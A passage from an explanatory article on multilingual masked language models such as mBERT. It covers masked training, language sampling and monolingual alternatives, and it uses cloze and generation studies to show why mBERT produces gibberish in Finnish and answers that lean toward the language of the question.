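# Uneven quality of multilingual masked language models across languages, and when a monolingual model is needed

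## What is a multilingual masked language model?

A masked language model is a neural network trained to fill in blanks. During training, some of the words in ordinary text are hidden, and the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) are gradually changed so that it gets better at guessing the hidden words from the words on both sides. A multilingual masked language model is trained this way on text in many languages, with one set of parameters for all of them. The best-known example is mBERT (multilingual BERT), which Google released in November 2018 after training it on the Wikipedias of 104 languages.

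mBERT saves a great deal of work by covering 104 languages with one model, but it does not serve them equally well. Wu and Dredze's *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?* (2020) found that mBERT mostly matched earlier methods in languages with plenty of text and did much worse than them in languages with little. Even some languages with plenty of text do better with a monolingual model, which is trained only on that language. Anyone who works in Finnish or Latvian therefore has to choose between using the shared model as it is and finding the text and computing time to train a separate one.

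These models are encoders, which take in a whole passage at once and turn it into numbers for other software to use. They are not chatbots, and they differ from decoders such as GPT, which produce text from left to right.

### Masked training on one sentence

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set out the method for English. The idea goes back to the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blanks exercise that Wilson Taylor proposed in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. An example sentence from Google's README for the BERT code, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), is "the man jumped up, put his basket on philammon's head".

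The first step is splitting. English BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries, which holds common words whole and covers rarer ones with fragments called subwords. "Basket" has an entry. "Philammon" does not, so the program breaks it into "phil", "am" and "mon". Punctuation counts separately, and the sentence comes to fifteen tokens, a token being one unit of the model's input. (Some languages break up far more than others, which causes trouble of its own.)

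The program then picks 15% of the tokens at random, which is about two in a sentence this short, say "basket" and the "am" of "philammon". It replaces each picked token with a special mask symbol 80% of the time and with a random vocabulary entry 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. The model has to predict the original token in all three cases. Devlin and colleagues chose this mix because the mask symbol never appears when people later adapt the model to a task, and they wanted to reduce this mismatch.

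The network then turns each token into a list of 768 numbers and passes the lists through twelve layers. Each layer updates every token's numbers using all the other tokens, to the left and to the right. In "he bought a ___ of milk", another example from the README, the clue to the answer ("gallon") is "milk", and a model that worked from left to right would have to fill the blank before reaching that word.

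At each hidden position the network ends up with a score *s* for every entry in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(s_w) / Σ_v exp(s_v)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so for "put his ___ on" the model outputs 30,000 probabilities that add up to one. "Hat" may well get a higher probability than "basket".

Training tries to reduce the loss, which is −ln p(correct token) averaged over the hidden positions. If the model gives "basket" a probability of 0.2 and "am" a probability of 0.9, the two losses are 1.61 and 0.11, and the average is 0.86. A model that gave every token in a 30,000-token vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of ln 30,000, or about 10.3. Researchers often report the exponential of the average loss, called the perplexity. Here it is about 2.4, which means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it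 were choosing among 2.4 equally likely tokens. The training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process on more text. BERT and mBERT also trained on a side task, predicting whether one passage really followed another in the source.

The "am" in the example is easy to guess, since hardly anything else fits between "phil" and "mon". Google also concluded that the original task was too easy for split words, and in May 2019 it released English models trained with all the pieces of a word hidden together. The large lowercase model's score on a standard question-answering test rose from 91.0 to 92.8. mBERT predates that change, so some of what it learned to do well is completing fragments, which is much easier than supplying a missing word.

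### Filling blanks and fine-tuning

One way to use the finished model is to give it a sentence with a gap and read off the probability of each candidate for filling it. Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (uncased)*, which describes an earlier version of mBERT, gives the example "Hello I'm a ___ model." The top candidates are "top" at 15% and "fashion" at 13%, followed by "good", "new" and "great" at around 3% or 4% each. Those five hold 38% of the probability, and the rest is spread over the remaining vocabulary of about a hundred thousand entries. The model learns to make these predictions in pretraining, the stage in which it learns from raw text without labels.

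But Hugging Face adds that the model is mostly meant for fine-tuning, and that is how most people have used it. Fine-tuning means taking the pretrained network, replacing its vocabulary-sized output layer with a small one that fits the task (such as two outputs for "positive" and "negative"), and training the whole network a little further on labelled examples. This takes much less computing time than pretraining. Google needed four days on 4 to 16 of its Cloud TPU machines to pretrain English BERT, but anyone with one such machine could reproduce any of the fine-tuned results in the BERT paper within an hour.

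A model can be poor at filling in blanks and still do well after fine-tuning. To fill a blank, it must pick the exact right entry from a vocabulary of many thousands, without any labelled data for the task. Fine-tuning provides labelled data, and the task often requires less specific information. For example, a model might represent that the gap in an Icelandic sentence calls for a noun in the dative case, but not which noun. That would be enough for tagging grammar but not for a cloze test.

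When Devlin and colleagues trained English models of six sizes, perplexity on hidden words fell from 5.84 for the smallest model to 3.23 for the largest, while accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another rose from 77.9% to 86.6%. With very long training, however, masked-word prediction can keep improving when task scores do not. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) trained encoders on as many as 8.8 trillion tokens and found that fine-tuned scores stopped improving after one or two trillion, although the masked-word loss kept falling, on held-out text as well. One measure is therefore not a reliable substitute for the other. Both experiments scored the models on English tasks, so they don't show how far the two measures diverge from one language to the next.

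Latvian provides a more extreme case. In *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (Znotins, 2026), the strongest model overall was trained to detect which words in a text a second, smaller network had replaced. It beat every multilingual model on most of the fine-tuned tasks, though its own training never involved predicting hidden words. Fine-tuned scores may therefore not measure how well a model fills in blanks.

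### mBERT and its 104 Wikipedias

Google released two multilingual models in November 2018. The first, on 3 November, covered 102 languages, converted text to lowercase and removed accents. The second, on 23 November, left the text unchanged and added Thai and Mongolian. Google recommended the second, and "mBERT" normally refers to that one.

mBERT has the same design as the smaller English BERT, with twelve layers and 768 numbers per token. Google gave its size as 110 million parameters, the same as the English model, but Znotins counts 178 million, and the higher figure fits the size of its vocabulary better. The model has a lookup table with 768 numbers for every vocabulary entry. English BERT has 30,000 entries, which take up 23 million of its 110 million parameters and leave 87 million for everything else. mBERT has about 120,000 entries by Znotins's count (110,000 according to Google's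 README for the multilingual models), which take up 92 million parameters. Adding the other 87 million gives 179 million. Over half of mBERT's parameters are therefore in the lookup table, and the layers that process context are no bigger than English BERT's, though they serve many languages instead of one.

All 104 languages share that one vocabulary, so every blank, in any language, has the same list of candidates, most of which belong to other languages. The input has no language label, so the model has to identify the language from the words. Google left the label out so that people could fine-tune the model in one language and then use it in another.

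The text came entirely from Wikipedia. Google started from the hundred largest Wikipedias and used everything in them except user and talk pages. Wu and Dredze measured the compressed download file for each language and got 15.5 GB for English and about 10 MB for Yoruba, a ratio of about 1,500 to 1. Only the German, Spanish, French and Russian files were at least a sixth the size of the English one, and 29 of the 99 languages Wu and Dredze listed had files under 44 MB. File size is only a rough measure of how much text there is, since the files include markup and some scripts take more bytes than others, but no reasonable correction would close a gap this wide.

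The size of a language's Wikipedia is a poor indicator of how many speakers it has. Punjabi, which has over a hundred million speakers, is in the same size band as Breton and Luxembourgish, while Cebuano, from the Philippines, is in the same band as Japanese and Chinese. In this field, "low-resource" means only that a language is short of usable training text.

Google knew that training on such a mixture as it stood would leave the small languages with next to nothing. It also did not want to go the other way and run the model thousands of times over a tiny Wikipedia, because a model can end up memorising a small text without learning much from it. Its compromise was to flatten the mixture. If P(L) is a language's share of all the text, the share it gets in training is

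q(L) = P(L)^0.7 / Σ_M P(M)^0.7

where the sum over all languages M just makes the new shares add up to one. Google's own example is English and Icelandic, with 1,000 times as much English. When one divides one share by the other, the sum cancels, and the new ratio is 1,000^0.7 = 10^2.1, or about 126 to 1. Google's README rounds this to 100. The same sum with Wu and Dredze's file sizes brings English and Yoruba from about 1,550 to 1 down to about 171 to 1.

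Flattening has a price, and the price is repetition. If English text is 1,000 times as plentiful but turns up only 126 times as often, then by the time the model has gone through the English Wikipedia once, it has gone through the Icelandic one about eight times. The choice of exponent sets the trade:

| Exponent | English to Icelandic in training | Passes through Icelandic per pass through English |
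|---|---|---|
| 1 (no flattening) | 1,000 : 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 (mBERT) | 126 : 1 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 32 : 1 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 8 : 1 | 126 |
| 0 (equal shares) | 1 : 1 | 1,000 |

The exponent of 0.7 was a judgement call, and Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *MMBERT*, lowered it to 0.3 for a newer multilingual model. Google also used the 0.7 weighting to build the vocabulary, so small languages got somewhat more entries than their raw share of text would have given them. Lowering the exponent makes the program sample small languages more often but adds no new text, so it still draws repeatedly on the same 10 MB of Yoruba Wikipedia.

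### The single-language models that followed

Besides English and multilingual BERT, Google released a Chinese model, then said it did not plan to release more single-language models. It acknowledged that the multilingual model was somewhat worse than a dedicated one for languages with a lot of text, but said it could not train and maintain dozens of dedicated models. It advised anyone who wanted the best results in another language to continue pretraining mBERT on text in that language.

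Others built dedicated models instead. Finnish got its own BERT in 2019, Latvian got one in 2020, and Icelandic got IceBERT in 2022. *moBERTo* (2026) lists CamemBERT for French, BERTimbau for Portuguese and PhoBERT for Vietnamese among the models that beat multilingual ones on tests in their own languages. According to *MoganBert-TR* (2026), BERTurk was long the default choice for Turkish, even though its developers never fully documented its training text.

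These models differ from mBERT in training data as well as in number of languages. The Latvian model was trained on about 500 million tokens, mostly news, which is about twenty times the Latvian text in mBERT's training data (some 25 million tokens from Wikipedia). IceBERT was trained on 2.7 billion tokens, a good part of them from the web. When such a model outperforms mBERT, the additional text may therefore explain as much of the improvement as training on a single language does, and separating the two effects requires a controlled experiment.

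Einarsson (2026), in *Beyond IceBERT*, trained Icelandic encoders of up to a billion parameters on 9 billion tokens, more than three times as many as IceBERT was trained on. mBERT is now mostly a reference point. Marone and colleagues note that people generally choose XLM-R instead, a multilingual model that Facebook's researchers trained on far more text, but much of the research into uneven quality is still based on mBERT.

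People still use masked language models in 2026, although they are thousands of times smaller than the models behind chatbots, mainly because they cost less to run. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), sorting a million encyclopedia entries into fixed categories cost between $7 and $11 with a fine-tuned encoder and between $463 and $2,702 with prompts to large models, which did not do it better. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) says companies keep encoders in production because of their low running costs and high quality per parameter, above all for search, where a system has to compare a query with a very large number of documents. Park and colleagues also list filtering training data for large models as a use. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (Reunamo, Peltonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that encoders need little memory, which suits users without much hardware.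 In smaller languages, an encoder can also do better than a large model, at least on narrow tasks. Znotins's 111-million-parameter Latvian model scored 83.0 at finding names in text, against 77.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5 with a few examples in the prompt. But on a Latvian test of everyday cause and effect, GPT-5 got 98.5% of the answers right and the small model 76.2%.

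## What goes wrong when the model fills in a blank?

When mBERT fills in a blank incorrectly, it usually produces a real word that doesn't suit the sentence in English, but a non-word in Finnish. *Is Multilingual BERT Fluent in Language Generation?* (Rönnqvist, Kanerva and colleagues, 2019) reports this difference. Few languages had their own BERT at the time, so most people working in other languages had only mBERT, which researchers often said informally was worse than a monolingual model. The study measured how much worse by having mBERT fill in blanks, take a grammar test, and write whole sentences.

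### The cloze test

Rönnqvist and colleagues took test sentences of 5 to 50 tokens from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in many languages that linguists have marked up for grammar. They hid a random 15% of the words in each sentence and had the model guess them all at once. If a word had several subwords, they hid them all, so that the model could not work out "philammon" from "phil" and "mon". Then they counted how often the model's top candidate for a hidden subword was the original.

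In English, the monolingual BERT got 45.9% of the subwords right and mBERT got 33.9%. In German, a monolingual model from Deepset got 43.9% and mBERT got 28.1%. The comparison included no monolingual models for the Nordic languages, where mBERT got 25.2% in Norwegian Bokmål, 25.1% in Danish, 22.3% in both Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, and 14.6% in Finnish.

The comparison slightly favours the monolingual models. English BERT was the lowercase version, which doesn't have to predict capital letters. A monolingual model also has fewer wrong answers to choose from, since its whole vocabulary belongs to the right language. *WikiBERT Models* (Pyysalo, Kanerva and colleagues, 2021), a later study from the same group, raised this second point when it repeated the test in 42 languages. With a different selection of sentences, mBERT scored 37.4% in English, 33.9% in German, 22.1% in Swedish and 12.9%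 in Finnish. The German score changed by almost six points from the earlier test, so small differences between languages mean little, but the order of the languages stayed the same.

Rönnqvist and colleagues stressed that they had tested one particular multilingual model, the one Google released. To find out whether multilingual training is worse than monolingual training in general, they would have had to train multilingual models themselves, which required far more computing power than they had.

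### What the wrong answers look like

Counting exact matches is harsh, because a blank often has several good answers. So the researchers also read through the answers in the four languages that at least one of them spoke fluently, and sorted them by hand into four groups:

- **Match:** a real word that fits the context in grammar and meaning. mBERT turned "Question about the sinking of the Titanic?" into "Questioning the sinking of the Titanic?", which is fine.
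- **Mismatch:** a real word that doesn't fit, as in "Those they are quite small" for "Those ones are quite small".
- **Copy:** an unnatural repeat of a nearby word, as in "a process process" for "a competitive process".
- **Gibberish:** subwords that don't form a word, or a meaningless run of tokens such as a string of punctuation marks. For "a full substantive reconciliation", mBERT gave "a full - of and reconciliation".

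| Language and model | Exact subwords | Match | Mismatch | Copy | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, monolingual | 45.9% | 88% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| English, mBERT | 33.9% | 72% | 15% | 8% | 6% |
| German, monolingual | 43.9% | 82% | 12% | 1% | 5% |
| German, mBERT | 28.1% | 69% | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| Swedish, mBERT | 22.3% | 56% | 19% | 2% | 23% |
| Finnish, mBERT | 14.6% | 42% | 15% | 3% | 39% |

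mBERT looks a good deal better by this reckoning. In English 72% of its words were acceptable, although it recovered only a third of the original subwords. But look at the mismatch column. mBERT produced real words that didn't fit about as often in Finnish as in English or German. What changes from language to language is the gibberish, which made up about a fifth of the unacceptable answers in English and two thirds in Finnish.

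Each row covers only 50 to 100 sentences and roughly 100 to 200 words, so a share near 40% has a margin of error of seven to ten points. The gap between Finnish and English in the share of gibberish is far too wide to be chance, but the gap between English and German could easily be.

One Finnish test sentence says that at Stoke, Gallagher mostly played as a winger, which was not one of his favourite positions. The test hid two of its words. For "pelasi" ("played"), mBERT offered "oli" ("was"), which reads perfectly well. For "lempipaikkojaan" ("of his favourite positions"), it offered "valäaäa", which means nothing. In another sentence, the future shrinks into a "makrokääpiöksi" (a macro-dwarf). mBERT filled the seven slots for that word with four full stops, two commas and, in the third slot, the fragment "ksi". The hidden word does end in "-ksi", which Finnish uses for turning into something,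 so mBERT apparently found the right grammatical case but not the rest of the word.

Rönnqvist and colleagues noticed that throughout the Finnish and Swedish answers, mBERT was good at function words (grammatical words such as "which" and "was") but failed completely on content words (mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives) that break into long strings of subwords. They noted this while reading the answers and did not publish separate counts for the two kinds of word or say how much of the 39% was punctuation.

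A newer paper, *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (Feldman, Barak and Peng, 2026), tested content words alone. The experiment hid one content word, again with all its pieces, in each of about 300 sentences per language, and counted an answer only if the whole word was right. mBERT got 14% right in German, 22% in English, 25% in Spanish, 28% in Russian, 44% in Chinese and close to zero in Turkish. All the other words in the sentence were visible this time, so the low scores can't come from hiding too much of the context. XLM-R, a newer model trained on much more text, did better in German (34%) and English (30%) but worse in Chinese (33%). Content words are therefore hard for both models, even in languages with plenty of text.

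Rönnqvist and colleagues pointed out that the test is harder in Finnish than in German because Finnish has fewer easy function words. Where English has "in the house", Finnish has the single word "talossa", so a random 15% of Finnish words will contain more nouns and verbs. Later figures from Pyysalo and colleagues suggest that this accounts for a good part of mBERT's gap between English and Finnish. Their Finnish-only model scored 27.7% and their English-only model 46.6%, a difference of 19 points, compared with 24.5 for mBERT. Some of those 19 points may come from the much smaller Finnish Wikipedia rather than from the language. But the Finnish-only model also got more than twice as many subwords right as mBERT, which the difficulty of Finnish can't explain.

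### Good at grammar, poor at writing

mBERT filled Finnish blanks badly, but a grammar test in the same study suggests that it still encodes useful information about Finnish sentences. The test was to tell whether an auxiliary verb, such as "will" or "has", belongs to the main clause. In "I will call when she has left", "will" does and "has" doesn't. The researchers trained a very simple classifier to answer this using only the 768 numbers that mBERT computes for the auxiliary in its last layer, with at most 3,031 examples per language. If a classifier that simple succeeds, the information must already be in the numbers.

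The classifier succeeded in every language. With mBERT it was right 93.2% of the time in Finnish, where always giving the more common answer would have scored 50.5%. It scored 93.0% in Swedish and 90% to 94% in Danish and the two forms of Norwegian. It did slightly better with mBERT than with the monolingual model in English (87.8% against 86.0%) and slightly worse in German (95.3% against 97.3%).

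But the question has only two answers, and auxiliaries are short, frequent words, which mBERT handles well. Its results varied more across languages on a different grammar test. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (2020) tested whether mBERT gives the correct form of a verb a higher probability than an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. In simple sentences, mBERT chose correctly every time in English and French and 95% of the time in German, but only 70% in Hebrew and 65% in Russian. When a prepositional phrase stood between subject and verb, the Russian score fell to 56%. The test left out verbs missing from mBERT's vocabulary, so it avoided the long words, split into pieces, that caused the trouble in Finnish.

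The third Turku task was the hardest. The researchers picked two sentences from each of 30 documents per language, and had the model write a replacement for each one using the sentences before and after it. The method, from Wang and Cho's *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak* (2019), starts with a row of mask symbols and repeatedly generates a subword at a random position until the text stops changing or 500 steps have passed. (Wang and Cho later corrected some of the assumptions behind the method, but it is still useful for comparing models.) Each replacement was as long as the original, with a minimum of 5 subwords and a maximum of 15. When the gaps were much longer, the generated text drifted off topic and often out of the language.

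| Language and model | Original, on topic | Original, off topic | Mostly copied | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, monolingual | 50% | 21% | 5% | 24% |
| English, mBERT | 7% | 2% | 38% | 53% |
| German, monolingual | 67% | 28% | 3% | 2% |
| German, mBERT | 17% | 13% | 48% | 22% |
| Swedish, mBERT | 10% | 5% | 47% | 37% |
| Finnish, mBERT | 19% | 2% | 37% | 43% |

Each row is based on 55 to 60 texts. In a review of a tattoo shop, English BERT generated a question about how the artist had come up with the design, while mBERT generated some full stops and then repeated the end of the next sentence. mBERT was no better at this in English than in Finnish, so more training text in a language doesn't seem to help much with generation. Rönnqvist and colleagues called its output practically useless and suspected that it had too little training in each language.

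Even a text that passes as on topic can be false. One of the Finnish texts that passed says, in good Finnish, that a euro bought 140 krónur at the start of the 1900s, before the euro existed. The categories measure fluency and relevance but not accuracy, which becomes a separate problem when the blank asks for a fact.

### Why a comma can win

It seems odd that a model with the right case ending should fill the rest of a noun with full stops. Part of the explanation is in the last step of the calculation, which gives every vocabulary entry its score. The score is a sum:

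s_w = c_w + f_w

Here c_w depends on the sentence, and f_w is a fixed amount that entry *w* receives in every blank. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that this fixed amount mostly reflects how common a word is. When they switched off the main component of f_w in English BERT, rare words gained probability and common ones lost it. The distance between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training text (measured as KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical) rose from 0.20 to 0.39.

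There is nothing wrong with having a fixed part, since common words do fill more blanks. The trouble starts when the sentence contributes little. Take an invented example, "The ___ examined the patient", with ten equally plausible nouns ("doctor", "nurse", "surgeon" and so on) and one comma as the only candidates. All the numbers are made up:

| Candidate | Fixed part | Context part, language known well | Resulting probability | Context part, language known badly | Resulting probability |
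|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of ten nouns | 2 | +8 | 10% | +2 | 7% |
| Comma | 6 | −2 | 0.02% | −0.5 | 31% |

In the second case, the context part is a quarter as strong. The model still gives nouns 69% of the probability, but that is split among ten nouns at about 7% each, so the comma ranks first. The program uses only the top candidate.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this splitting in GPT-2 and GPT-3. When asked for the most populous country in North America, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A.", because more common names for the United States take most of the probability. The paper corrects for this by dividing each answer's probability by the probability it would have without the question. In the invented example, the comma would have 85% on the fixed part alone, and each noun 1.5%. Dividing gives about 0.4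 for the comma and 4.5 for a noun, so the nouns rank higher. With the largest GPT-3, this correction raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on a test where the model had to pick the most likely continuation of a text.

Removing the fixed part would not rescue a weak model. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed its main component from the smallest GPT-2, the model's perplexity on human-written text rose from 19.4 to 65.9. In the largest GPT-2, it rose only from 11.4 to 12.1. They think small models estimate the probability of rare words badly, so promoting those words does harm. A model that is weak in Finnish would presumably have the same problem and predict the wrong rare words instead of commas.

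Several other experiments fit the idea that a masked model falls back on frequent tokens when it has little other information. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained BERT and three other models on English and checked their predictions at about 200 points during training. Early on, all four predicted words roughly according to raw frequency, whatever the context. They then began to use the neighbouring words, and only later picked up subtler patterns. Frequency alone explained over 90% of the variation in when a model learned a word, with "the", "and" and "of" among the first and "giraffe", "popsicle" and "zebra" among the last. If mBERT is still at an earlier stage in Finnish than in English, as the Turku group suspected, that would produce the pattern they saw.

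Damage to a trained model has a similar effect. A few of the 768 positions in BERT's vectors behave very differently from the rest. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) disabled them and found that, on 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, the model predicted more of the tokens that were very frequent in training and fewer of the rare ones. Disabling the most important of these positions made it predict more punctuation, nouns, symbols and prepositions. Frequency also affects intact models. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) found that models including RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, were up to 13.7 points better at identifying the grammatical sentence in a pair when it had the more frequent words.

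Punctuation has another advantage. A punctuation mark is always a single token, as Pyysalo and colleagues note of BERT's tokenization, whereas a noun may be several. *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (2023) found something comparable with two models trained on medical text. The model whose vocabulary probably contained more of the most common words as single tokens did better on those words and worse on fairly common ones. The paper attributes this to a bias towards predicting words that the model can produce as one token.

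The other advantage is found only in multilingual models. Nearly every language in mBERT uses the full stop and most use the same comma, while a Finnish word appears mostly in Finnish text. Suppose Finnish supplies 1% of the training text. A word that makes up one in a thousand Finnish tokens then makes up one in a hundred thousand tokens of the whole mixture, while the comma keeps its share. If the fixed parts matched the frequencies in the mixture exactly, the Finnish word would be ln 100, or about 4.6 points, further behind the comma than in a Finnish-only model. The sentence would have to make up the difference by showing clearly that the language is Finnish. This figure is calculated, not measured. Kobayashi and colleagues studied English BERT and GPT-2, and the frequency experiments above also used models other than mBERT.

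### Why the pieces do not make a word

The comma's advantage is greatest in the middle of a long hidden word. mBERT was trained with random 15% masking, so the chance of hiding both pieces of a given two-piece word was 0.15², or one in 44. For a seven-piece word such as the macro-dwarf, it was 0.15⁷, about one in 585,000. mBERT had therefore hardly ever trained on blanks like those in the cloze test. Rönnqvist and colleagues made the same point about the writing task, in which the model fills a long row of blanks.

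Newer systems have the same problem on a larger scale. Masked diffusion models are large language models that generate text by filling in a row of blanks over several rounds, and their training is much like BERT's. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) shows that when one of them, LLaDA, has to fill every blank at once, it predicts an approximate answer in the first few positions, followed by "the", "and" and long rows of commas. The paper's explanation is that a blank far from any visible text could follow many different words. Each content word is likely after only a few of them, but a comma or an "and" is possible after nearly all, so it remains probable when the model averages over them.

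That explains the punctuation, but "valäaäa" contains no punctuation. Non-words like this one come from the way the model fills several blanks at once. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, pointed out that BERT treats the hidden tokens as independent of each other once the visible ones are given:

p(x₁, x₂ | visible) ≈ p(x₁ | visible) × p(x₂ | visible)

The model computes a separate list of probabilities for each blank, without accounting for what goes into the other. This is often harmless when the two blanks hold different words, but it can cause serious errors when they hold pieces of the same word.

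Suppose the hidden word has two pieces, and the model assigns 40% probability to "dentist" (dent + ist), 35% to "physician" (phys + ician) and 25% to "optician" (opt + ician). The most likely first piece is "dent", at 40%, and the most likely second piece is "ician", at 35% + 25% = 60%. Filling each blank with its most likely piece gives "dentician", which is none of the three words.

| First piece | with "ist" (40%) | with "ician" (60%) |
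|---|---|---|
| dent (40%) | dentist, 16% | dentician, 24% |
| phys (35%) | physist, 14% | physician, 21% |
| opt (25%) | optist, 10% | optician, 15% |

Under the independence assumption, the non-word is the most likely of the six combinations, even though the model's distribution over whole words gives it zero probability. One of the Swedish answers looks very much like this kind of error. For "läkaren" ("the doctor"), mBERT wrote "psnologen .". This is close to "psykologen" ("the psychologist"), which would be a reasonable guess, but the middle is wrong and there is a stray full stop.

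This effect is well known in work on masked diffusion models, and *Fast-dLLM++* (2026) calls it the curse of parallelism. Filling more blanks at once saves time but produces tokens that are plausible individually and inconsistent together. The alternative is to fill one blank, then run the model again with that blank filled before choosing the next. In the example, once "dent" is in place only "ist" can follow, which gives "dentist". If the program starts with the second blank, it picks "ician", and then "phys" beats "opt", which gives "physician". Filling blanks one at a time takes one run of the model per blank instead of one run for all of them, as *PIG* (2026) explains.

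Independence can't fully explain the gibberish, because the monolingual models in the Turku cloze test also filled every blank at once, and only 1% of their English answers and 5% of their German ones were gibberish. The independence assumption causes the most errors when no word is clearly the most likely. If the invented model had given "dentist" 80%, "dent" and "ist" would each have been the top prediction for their blanks, and the pieces would have matched. The assumption also doesn't affect words that are a single token, and a monolingual model tends to have more of its language's words as single tokens.

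Filling the blanks one at a time would not be enough to fix mBERT either. In the writing task, the program worked on one position at a time, so each new subword could depend on its neighbours, but between 22% and 53% of mBERT's output was still gibberish.

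## Does the model favour some languages in its answers?

When mBERT fills in a blank with a fact, its answer depends on the language of the question. For a set of products, artworks and other creations, its most frequent answer to "X was created in ___" was Japan in English and Italy in Italian. The model shows three different effects, and not all of them favour English. Its answers tend towards things associated with the language of the question, whichever language that is. It also recalls more facts in some languages than in others, usually most in English. And its grammar in other languages leans towards English patterns. A model could have any one of these faults without the others, so each needs its own test.

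### Italian questions get Italian answers

Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, measured the drift with an existing English set of fill-in-the-blank facts, such as "Paris is the capital of ___". They translated the sentence templates with Google Translate and took the translated names from Google's and Wikidata's databases. Names were missing for many facts, so they kept only the 53 languages in which they could translate at least a fifth of the facts. They limited mBERT to the answers that occur for each type of question, because otherwise it tended to fill "X was born in ___" with a year.

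The table gives mBERT's two most frequent answers to four types of question, translated into English, with the number of times it gave each.

| Question | In English | In German | In Dutch | In Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X was created in ___ | Japan (170), Italy (56) | Germany (217), Japan (70) | Netherlands (172), Italy (50) | Italy (167), Japan (92) |
| X is a legal term in ___ | India (12), Germany (11) | Germany (36), Russia (9) | Netherlands (22), Belgium (12) | Italy (31), Germany (16) |
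| X has the position of ___ | bishop (468), God (68) | economist (261), councillor (108) | mayor (400), bishop (276) | pastor (289), pope (138) |
| X plays ___ | guitar (431), piano (165) | guitar (312), piano (204) | piano (581), harp (42) | harp (188), piano (139) |

The effect is strongest when the answer is a country. But when the question asks who developed a product, the top answer is Microsoft in all four languages, given between 153 and 217 times in each. Some of the differences, such as the harps in Italian, have no obvious connection to national culture.

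In *DLAMA*, Keleg and Magdy (2023) objected that skewed answers are not a bias if the correct answers are skewed too. In the English version of Multilingual LAMA, "Islam" is the correct answer to 53.7% of the questions about the religion of a person or place, so a model that always gave that answer would get more than half of them right. In Russian, mBERT got 54.6% of these questions right, but that score doesn't show whether it knew the answers or habitually gave one that happened to be correct.

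The objection doesn't explain the country answers, though, because Kassner and colleagues asked about the same facts in all four languages, so the right answers were the same in each. The most common answer about religion also varied by language. It was Christianity in Armenian, Buddhism in Thai and Korean, and Hinduism in Tamil.

Monolingual models show the same tendency. Keleg and Magdy prompted an Arabic BERT for the original language of various Western works, and it predicted "Arabic" for 30.8% of them. English BERT predicted "English" for 44.6% of Arab works. English BERT also tended to predict "Japan" as the country of origin for both Arab and Western items, so mBERT's preference for Japan in English probably didn't come from multilingual training. Models seem to learn which subjects are common in each language's text, and mBERT seems to keep much of this separate by language even though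 its languages share parameters.

Asking the same question in many languages and taking a vote can offset the drift. Suppose five languages vote on where a Japanese camera comes from. The German, Dutch and Italian questions get Germany, the Netherlands and Italy, while the English and French questions both get Japan, which wins with two votes even though most of the answers are wrong. Kassner and colleagues took such a vote among mBERT's answers and got 41.1% right, compared with 35.0% for mBERT in English alone and 38.5% for English BERT. On a harder subset, which leaves out facts that a name gives away (such as the birthplace of an Italian with an Italian-sounding name), the scores were 32.1%, 25.7% and 29.0%. They presumed that part of the gain came from cancelling out the drift.

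Current chatbots' answers also vary with the language of the question. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven chatbots about 21 disputed inventions in twelve languages, collecting about 76,000 answers. When asked who invented the radio, the chatbots mentioned the Russian pioneer Alexander Popov in 85% of answers in Russian and about half of those in other languages. Bi Sheng, the Chinese claimant to movable type, appeared 19 percentage points more often in Chinese, and the aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont appeared 15 points more often in Portuguese. Bell, Newton and the Wrights appeared in 98% to 100% of answers whatever the language. Only 4.6% of all answers named a single inventor, so the language mostly affected which other inventors the chatbots mentioned.

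The question's language influences a model's answer, but so does a competing bias towards the United States. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the first president, and put them to 32 models in twelve languages without naming a country. In the eleven languages other than English, the US answer was correct by coincidence in about 26% of cases (Indonesia and the US both have a drinking age of 21, for instance), but it appeared in 50% of responses. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date for the American constitution.

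The US answer appeared alongside a correct local one in 17.5% of responses and replaced it in 6.5%. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile, because a chatbot can mention the local answer more often in the local language and still add the American one. The bias towards the US was also stronger in models after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) than in the same models before it. Mor-Lan and colleagues connect this to the tuned models' tendency to list several answers, where the extra one is usually the US answer.

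Language preference can also affect how a model uses documents. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs (2026)* tested models on texts in different languages that contradicted each other. The models mostly gave one answer without mentioning the conflict, and several clearly favoured the text in the language of the question.

### Facts that turn up in one language only

Answering "Italy" too often lowers mBERT's accuracy somewhat, but its recall also differs between languages for other reasons. Kassner and colleagues divided its score in each language by its English score on the same facts. This ratio ranged from about 20% to nearly 100%, and was under 60% in 32 of the 53 languages.

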